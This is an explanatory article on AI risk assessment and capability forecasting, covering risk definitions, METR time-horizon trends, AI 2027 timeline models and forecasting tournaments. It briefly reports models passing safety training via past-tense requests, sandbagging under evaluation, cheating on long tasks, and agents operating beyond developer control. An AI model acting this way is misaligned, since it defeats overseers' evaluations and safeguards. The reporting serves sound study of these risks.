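# Forecasting and risk-assessment tools for artificial intelligence, and how far methods from other fields can be adapted

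## What a risk assessment contains and why AI is hard to assess

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with a system or activity, how likely that is and how much damage it would do, usually so that someone can decide whether to go ahead. Engineers developed its best-known methods in nuclear power and aerospace, and insurers and flood planners have their own. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies and the governments that regulate them have begun to borrow from all of these methods.

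AI developers are under pressure to borrow methods from other fields, partly because the European Union's AI Act and California's law SB 53 call on developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess large-scale risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither law specifies a method in much detail. Older industries already have methods, but these depend on conditions that AI often fails to meet.

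### Three questions

A common definition of risk in engineering comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), a paper that takes many of its examples from nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, how bad is it? Every answer to the first question is a scenario, s. Attach to it a probability, p, and a measure of damage, x, and the risk is the complete list of these triplets:

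R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

People often shorten this to "probability times consequence". TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* explains that this gives an expected loss in a unit such as euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought the shortcut misleading. Suppose one danger has a 1-in-10 chance each year of costing a bank $1 million, and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of costing it $1 billion. Both have an expected loss of $100,000 a year, yet the bank could pay for the first out of ordinary income and might not survive the second. To show this difference, an analyst can sort the scenarios by severity and plot, for each level of damage, the probability of a loss at least that large. The curve for the first danger stays at 1 in 10 up to $1 million and then drops to zero, while the curve for the second stays at 1 in 10,000 up to $1 billion.

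Many assessments don't produce a curve. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) distinguishes quantitative work, which produces a probability distribution over outcomes, from qualitative work, which generally produces adjectives such as "small". According to Jackson and colleagues, most of the limits that AI developers have set for themselves are still qualitative.

### Hazard and harm

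A hazard is a source of possible harm. A harm is damage that occurs in the world, measured in deaths, money or some other stated unit. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat but a small one to someone crossing it on the *Queen Elizabeth*.

For AI, take a model that scores well on a test of hacking skill. The model, with its ability, is the hazard. Money stolen from a bank is the harm. A good deal has to happen in between, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, use the term risk scenario for the ordered chain of events that joins one hazard to one harm. One such chain might run:

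1. A criminal group gains access to the model and gets round its refusals.
2. The model finds a flaw in the bank's software.
3. The group uses the flaw to enter the bank's network, and no alarm goes off.
4. The group transfers money out, and the bank fails to stop the transfer.
5. The bank has lost $5 million.

If any link breaks, the harm does not follow. The risk can therefore change a great deal while the hazard stays the same, for example if the bank repairs its software or a more patient gang comes along. Thieves robbed banks online before they had AI. The level of theft without AI is the baseline, and the increase due to AI is the uplift. An assessor who gives a figure needs to say whether it covers all theft or only the uplift.

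Authors use these terms slightly differently. International standards treat a hazard as one of several kinds of "risk source". In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give poor data quality and unclear authority over decisions as examples of other kinds. They also find that developers' safety frameworks, the policies that tie test results to precautions, concentrate on a model's capabilities and tendencies. The frameworks give less attention to how people gain access to the model and what they connect it to, which could matter as much for the bank as the test score.

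### Identifying, analysing and evaluating

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) follows the international standard ISO 31000 in dividing risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. During identification, assessors look for hazards and describe the scenarios they could lead to. In the bank example, they would ask who might want to use the model for theft, against which targets, and how else it might cause a loss. During analysis, they study causes and consequences and estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is. During evaluation, they compare the result with a standard of acceptability and decide whether the risk needs treatment.

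Assessors should set that standard before the analysis starts, because an assessor who chooses it after seeing the estimate can make almost any result acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues place it in a planning stage that comes before the other steps.

The word "evaluation" is confusing here because AI developers also use it for tests of their models. Such tests supply evidence for the first two steps but do not settle whether a risk is acceptable. Developers commonly make that decision themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review whose advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, found no established mechanism for checking the decision before a release.

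### Two kinds of uncertainty

An estimate of likelihood can be uncertain because of natural variability, which engineers call aleatory uncertainty, or because of lack of knowledge, which they call epistemic uncertainty. The results of coin tosses vary however well we know the coin, which is aleatory uncertainty. Not knowing whether the coin is fair is epistemic uncertainty. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

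Suppose the criminal group makes 20 separate attempts on the bank with the model's help, each with the same chance of success. If that chance is 1 in 100, all 20 attempts fail about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If it is 1 in 5, all 20 fail about 1% of the time. The role of luck within each case is variability, while uncertainty about which case is true comes from a lack of knowledge. An assessor who finds the two cases equally plausible could average them and report a 41% chance that every attempt fails, but the true chance is either much higher or much lower, and further testing might reveal which.

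Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. To put belief on a scale, they imagined drawing blindfolded from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less. Aven (2010) describes the same distinction, with relative frequencies for situations that repeat and subjective probabilities for unique ones.

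The most serious AI risks involve unique events. Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to lack of knowledge. The historical record is short and outsiders have limited access. A model's inner workings come from training rather than component-by-component design, so even its developers cannot work out its behaviour from a design plan. For high-stakes decisions, Touzet and colleagues prefer a family of risk curves to a single curve, because the spread between the curves shows how much the sources, such as individual experts, disagree.

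Probability in this sense depends on what a person knows, so two competent assessors can estimate different probabilities for the same model. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox, and who would have said that reaching in was perfectly safe. Outside assessors of AI can likewise lack important information, because developers often keep their training data and internal test results private.

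### What a capability evaluation can show

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. For example, testers might give a model a series of computer systems to break into and count how many it breaches. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two common ways of drawing conclusions about risk from such results. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that was already considered safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on the same tests, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous. A bottleneck assessment looks for a particular skill that experts believe would-be attackers lack and would need in order to cause severe harm. For novices who want a biological weapon, that might be laboratory skill.

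Both inferences depend on something outside the test. The first is sound only if the earlier judgement was right and remains so, and the second only if the experts found the true bottleneck. Threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker would proceed, therefore underlies the tests that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

A high score on a sound test shows that the model has the skill under the test conditions. Some tests are unsound, and Bengio and colleagues note that models can pass multiple-choice tests by using shortcuts. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may allow the model fewer attempts, less computing power or poorer tools than its later users will have, and that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the result.

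Capability scores also don't specify an attacker, a target or a loss. Touzet and colleagues treat them as inputs to a risk estimate and criticise the habit of reading them as the estimate itself. Scores and risk can diverge in ordinary use as well as in crime. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still produced unsafe or ambiguous answers.

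### Forecasts and risk assessments

A forecast states what will happen and when, for example that by the end of next year some model will be able to break into a defended company network unaided. A risk assessment is an analysis of how a given system could cause harm. Forecasters can get the date right without knowing what damage will follow, and an assessment that is sound for today's model can be obsolete in six months.

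Assessors need forecasts to know which abilities to prepare tests for, and how soon. Bengio and colleagues list forecasting among the methods of identifying risks. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025) on the website of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, combines estimates of when models may reach higher tiers of risk with set points for testing. Forecasters, in turn, draw trends from the results of capability evaluations and can use risk scenarios to decide which abilities are worth forecasting. If entering the bank's network is the hard step, forecasting when models can do it matters more than forecasting when they can write convincing emails.

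Risk assessment and forecasting overlap when an assessor gives the probability of a loss within the coming year. That probability depends partly on how models, thieves and banks will change during the year, which the assessor has to forecast.

### When assessments happen

A risk assessment can take place as early as the planning stage of a research project. Koessler and Schuett mention a checklist by Hendrycks and Mazeika for judging how a proposed project might affect existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent civilisational collapse. Before training, developers know roughly how large their model will be and what data they will use, but they have nothing to test, so they have to rely mostly on forecasts and results from earlier models. In a survey of 51 experts that Koessler and Schuett report, 94% agreed that companies should assess risks before training, and 98%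 agreed that they should do so before deployment.

AI companies often use a finished model internally before releasing it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the world's most advanced future systems to be used internally first. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. A model that writes its developer's code can do damage before any customer has access to it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use rather than after. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an early attempt at such an assessment. This pilot examined the risk that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI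 would operate outside their developers' control.

The most familiar risk assessment is the one done before a model's release. If anyone will be able to download the model, this assessment is also the last chance to hold it back. After release, assessors can compare their predictions with events. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of information for this: where businesses have built the model into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. All three are patchy because much of the reporting is voluntary.

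### Five assumptions

Borrowed methods worked in their original fields because certain things were true there, at least roughly. Five of these conditions matter most for AI:

1. Assessors can list the ways in which the system can fail.
2. Data on past failures exist.
3. The system stays the same after the assessment.
4. Assessors know how failures depend on one another.
5. Nothing adapts to defeat the assessment.

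In nuclear power, engineers can specify and bound most failures, such as a broken pipe or a stopped pump. Fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes, depend on this. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear plants, objected that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and proposed adding an entry called "other" with its own probability. They added that any alternative to reactors would have unlisted dangers too. Their approach works well when "other" is a small part of the risk. With a general-purpose model it may be most of the risk, because people can type anything into the model and use it in ways its developer never considered. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense, a method few assessors would have thought to list.

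The second assumption holds well for flood insurance, because actuaries can check their models against flood records. AI has no such record of catastrophes, and Jackson and colleagues find near misses poorly documented. Databases of lesser incidents favour those that attracted public attention, and investigators of a bank theft, for example, may never learn whether the thieves had help from AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a model of catastrophes until some occur, even though the model is meant to help prevent them.

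Conventional control systems come close to meeting the third assumption, because their logic stays the same after the assessment unless engineers change it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares a modern AI system to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself in operation. Developers also keep releasing new versions and fine-tuning old ones, which means training them further on new examples. Fine-tuning can have odd side effects. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating incorrect beliefs, but their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models.

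The power grid illustrates the fourth assumption. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that an engineer can draw the generators, lines and breakers, see which of them back each other up, and combine their failure rates. The drawing matters because dependence between failures can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100 will both fail 1 time in 10,000 if the failures are unrelated. If one cause defeats both, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the figure can be as high as 1 in 100. AI assessors seldom know where in that range their own case falls. Many applications run on the same few models, and Bengio and colleagues warn that even separately developed models may share weaknesses. Attackers' advantages are linked as well. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too, yet Jackson and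 colleagues find that most current risk models treat such quantities as independent. Modelling the links is laborious, since ten uncertain quantities form 45 pairs.

The fifth assumption is safe in hydrology, because rivers do not adapt to flood defences, but it is not safe in bank security, because thieves do adapt. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. An analyst who counts 100 failed attempts and projects the same rate onto the next will underestimate the danger, because the attacker has learned from the failures. Security specialists have always faced this problem, but AI adds another, because the system under test may itself respond to the testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern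 known as sandbagging. A low score on the hacking test could therefore mean that the model lacks the skill or that it is sandbagging, and an assessor cannot tell which from the score alone.

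## Forecasting AI capabilities from past trends

To make a trend forecast, a forecaster chooses a measure of progress, fits a curve to its past values, extends the curve to a later date and states how far off the prediction could be. The best-known forecasts of this kind for AI use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Forecasters used the same method for aircraft, computer chips and solar panels long before that, and researchers have measured how wrong those forecasts tended to be.

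### Experience curves and Moore's law

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of building an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this an experience curve. If the cost falls 20% per doubling, an aircraft that costs $100,000 when the factory has built 100 of them costs $80,000 at 200 and $64,000 at 400.

Moore's law uses calendar time instead of output. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, suggested in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to about two years. Over ten years, that change reduces the predicted growth from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of about 32.

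*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested such rules on 62 technologies by forecasting later costs from earlier ones. Wright's rule did best, closely followed by a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year. The error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew roughly with the square of the number of years ahead, so forecasting twice as far ahead made it about four times as large.

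Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, treated progress as a steady trend plus random yearly shocks. In the simplest version, a forecaster with m years of data who looks τ years ahead has an error, again on a logarithmic scale, with variance

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from misjudging the trend because the record is short, and it matters a great deal for AI. With three years of data and a forecast three years ahead, the two terms are equal. At six years ahead the second is twice the first.

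AI forecasters also have a less solid measure than the number of components on a chip, which anyone can count. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, and its value depends on the statistical model used.

### METR's time horizon, step by step

The time horizon comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR reasoned that AI agents often have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out single steps, so the length of a task should be a good predictor of whether an agent can finish it.

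According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people finish in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. METR then gives the AI model suitable tools and runs it six times on each task. A program scores every run as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.

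METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results for each model. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

More capable models have a higher α, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported METR's 2025 time horizon figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.56, so GPT-5 would succeed about 36% of the time on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon.

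A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model usually finishes several times faster. That success rate is an average, and the chance of success varies between tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

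Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a trend. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so METR found this exponential growth in the data rather than building it in.

### Projecting the curve

If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is

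H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

If AI models can now complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that length doubles every four months, it will reach 64 hours in two years (six doublings). If it doubles every seven months, it will reach about 11 hours (about 3.4 doublings). A forecaster who can only place the doubling time between four and seven months therefore can't tell whether models will manage a long day's work or more than a week's.

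Both rates have some support in METR's data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update that uses 228 tasks instead of 170, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At those rates, a one-hour time horizon would grow in two years to about 13, 48 and 300 hours respectively. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a later METR fit of 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. Over the same two years, that interval gives a range of 25 to 130 hours, which is narrower than the range from changing the start year.

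Statistics alone can't settle which start year to use, because the answer depends on why growth sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending. So far, forecasts that assumed a slowdown have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that in early 2025 he often put his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one, and that AI progress then followed the faster one.

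Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated horizons more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with those times treated as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people, however, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles but the slope of the trend stays the same.

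Suppose a model has a 12-hour horizon and the forecaster wants to know when a successor will reach a working month, about 167 hours. At 129 days per doubling, this takes 16 months. If the starting horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the date shifts by about five months. Using the doubling time since 2019 instead shifts it by eight. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which could bias the slope of the trend itself.

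### Running out of long tasks

A benchmark saturates when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. METR's task suite is close to saturation. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours according to Metavert, after METR corrected an initial estimate of 14.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 software tasks in the dataset that should take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. At the recent pace, the horizon grows from 12 hours to 16 in less than two months.

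Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because people have to do them to establish how long they take. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 suite, METR had timed people on only five and had estimated the rest. Cheating is also a problem on long tasks. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

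Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

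Saturation also misleads people who extrapolate percentage scores. Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. One of his mistakes, he writes, was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as small, when it was as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Gains also look small near the top of the scale. A model that doubles its odds of success goes from 50% to 67%, but one that starts at 94% only gets to 97%, so a forecaster looking at the raw scores might think that progress had stalled.

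One way around this is to combine many benchmarks into an index, so that new tests can replace old ones as models approach the maximum score. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). However, index points have no everyday meaning. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has an even scale, on which one more unit always means the same improvement. Time horizons are also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

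### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR likens the time humans take on them to the time a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project would need. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates that the extrapolated horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026, or 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes for its internal research work.

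The ratio is probably too large. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from ECI scores, not a METR measurement, and it lies in the range where METR doesn't trust its suite. When Naam used the same models on both sides of the comparison, the ratio fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Even a thirtyfold gap is serious, though, and other evidence also suggests a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

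The rate of growth may carry over to other fields better than the level, since METR found similar exponential trends there but very different horizons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives more reason for caution about the recent speed-up, which it finds mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers have concentrated their training. For the bank theft, this suggests that AI's ability to break into a network could follow the coding trend fairly closely, while its ability to win an employee's trust over several weeks might not.

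### From a curve to a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses past trends to estimate when AI research will be automated. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

The group's 2025 model extended METR's horizon trend to the level at which AI could take over coding, and gave a good deal of weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of 40 months, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon at month 40.

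In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous writer titotal (2025) objected that this result follows from the shape of the curve and hardly depends on what AI can do today. The arithmetic supports this. A model that starts at one-hour tasks needs 27 months to reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, and a model that starts at one-minute tasks needs 33. With ordinary exponential growth, the gap between them would be 24 months instead of six.

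Defenders of the superexponential curve argue that an AI able to do anything a person can do, however long it takes, has no finite horizon, so the line has to bend upwards before such an AI arrives. This is a fair argument for a bend, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure. In the LessWrong thread where tdo posted GPT-5's results, another user noted that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Todd's figures put the 80% horizon at three hours in April 2026. The curve rose too fast, though most forecasters had not expected a three-hour horizon until the end of 2026.

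In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before then. By August 2026 the group had also lost some confidence in time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an "automated coder", meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

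The group therefore gave most weight to a different input, the factor by which AI already speeds up programmers, which it calls "uplift" (here the word has nothing to do with harm). In the simple version of its forecast, the speed-up minus one doubles at fixed intervals. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

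This date is sensitive to the inputs. With a doubling time of 3.5 months the wait is 15 months, and with a present speed-up of 1.2 it is 33 months. The evidence for either input is thin. Anthropic's employees reported that their speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while a METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thought too low. Kokotajlo took some confidence from getting similar dates using speed-up, revenue and time horizon. But he had guessed the parameters for all three, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

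The published dates have moved in both directions, and the milestone has changed along the way:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | All the authors: probably in 2027 |

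The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the first two dates, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the others. All the later forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

The main cause of the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most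 aggressive model had put the chance of that result below 4%.

They then discarded every simulated future that did not match the new figure. Those that remained had a median date of February 2027, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Because the model had just failed badly, the few runs that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons, and the group could not say with confidence why the model had failed. Outsiders also cannot easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

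### Why a date is not a risk estimate

Cyber risk models that start from benchmark scores also have to estimate the chance that criminals obtain a capable AI model and the chance that they succeed in using it. Suppose forecasters give a 70% chance that within a year some AI model will be able to break into a defended bank network unaided. A criminal group might have a 1-in-10 chance of getting hold of the model if the developer restricts access, and a 9-in-10 chance if anyone can download it. If a group with the model has a 1-in-5 chance of getting money out, the same capability forecast leads to a 1.4% probability of theft with restricted access and 12.6% with open download.

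The success rate that matters also depends on the harm. A model that succeeds half the time may be good enough for a thief, who can try again, although retries won't help with tasks it always fails. A bank that lets an AI agent change its payment software cares about the one run in a hundred that goes wrong. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

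Some developers nevertheless tie precautions directly to a trend. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at the point where AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. The measurement has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold of 2.

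## Forecasts by experts, superforecasters and language models

Researchers ask people, and increasingly language models, to estimate the probability that AI will cause harm, because trend lines for AI abilities don't provide it. They usually do this through a forecasting tournament, in which many forecasters answer the same questions and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known.

### How a tournament works

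A tournament question needs a deadline and a resolution rule, which fixes in advance what counts as a yes. "Will criminals use AI to rob a bank?" is too vague to score. A usable version would be "Will thieves take at least $5 million from an American bank by December 31, 2027, in an attack where the FBI reports that they used AI?" This version misses any theft in which investigators never learn about the AI.

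Each forecaster gives a probability, often with written reasons, and the organisers combine the answers, usually by taking the median. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.3%. The median limits the effect of one careless answer, but it would still be 1% if the most worried forecaster had answered 90%.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics in the 1980s. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts that these experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group who did much better, and called them superforecasters. Their record comes mainly from short-range questions about geopolitics and the economy.

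### The Brier score and rare events

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(p − o)²

averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The rule rewards honesty. If the true chance is q, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

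The Brier score is almost useless for judging forecasts of rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it doesn't happen. Their scores are 0.0001 and 0.00000001. The forecasts differ by a factor of 100, but the scores differ by only about one ten-thousandth of a point, much less than the ordinary differences between good forecasters. The lower forecast also gets the better score, even if the true risk was 1%.

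Asking more questions helps identify the better forecaster, but slowly. If the true chance of each event were 1%, it would take about 1,600 independent questions for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error, and there are not that many independent catastrophes to ask about. A logarithmic score penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily, but only after one of the events has happened.

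### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose president is Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In a forum post written with the institute, Hadshar describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages, partly in teams, with prizes for good written arguments. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing one by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 2.13%. For extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

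FRI used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030 because it could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasters. Forecasters also predicted the other participants' answers, and were scored on the accuracy of those predictions. Those with high scores tended to give lower risk estimates, but this is weak evidence that the risks are low, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests that they may simply know one another's views, since they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

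In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. They suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, which fits that explanation.

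The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports short-run results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't cautious about all technology.

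Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. FRI also found that the correlations between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's current project with human forecasters is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

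In the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. These figures are lower than the ones experts gave in 2022, but the panel is a different group of people, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert puts the risk by 2050 at 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

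The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. The experts' forecasts therefore imply roughly a 15% chance of such an event in the next five years, which is large enough for ordinary scoring to be informative.

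### Who has been right about AI progress?

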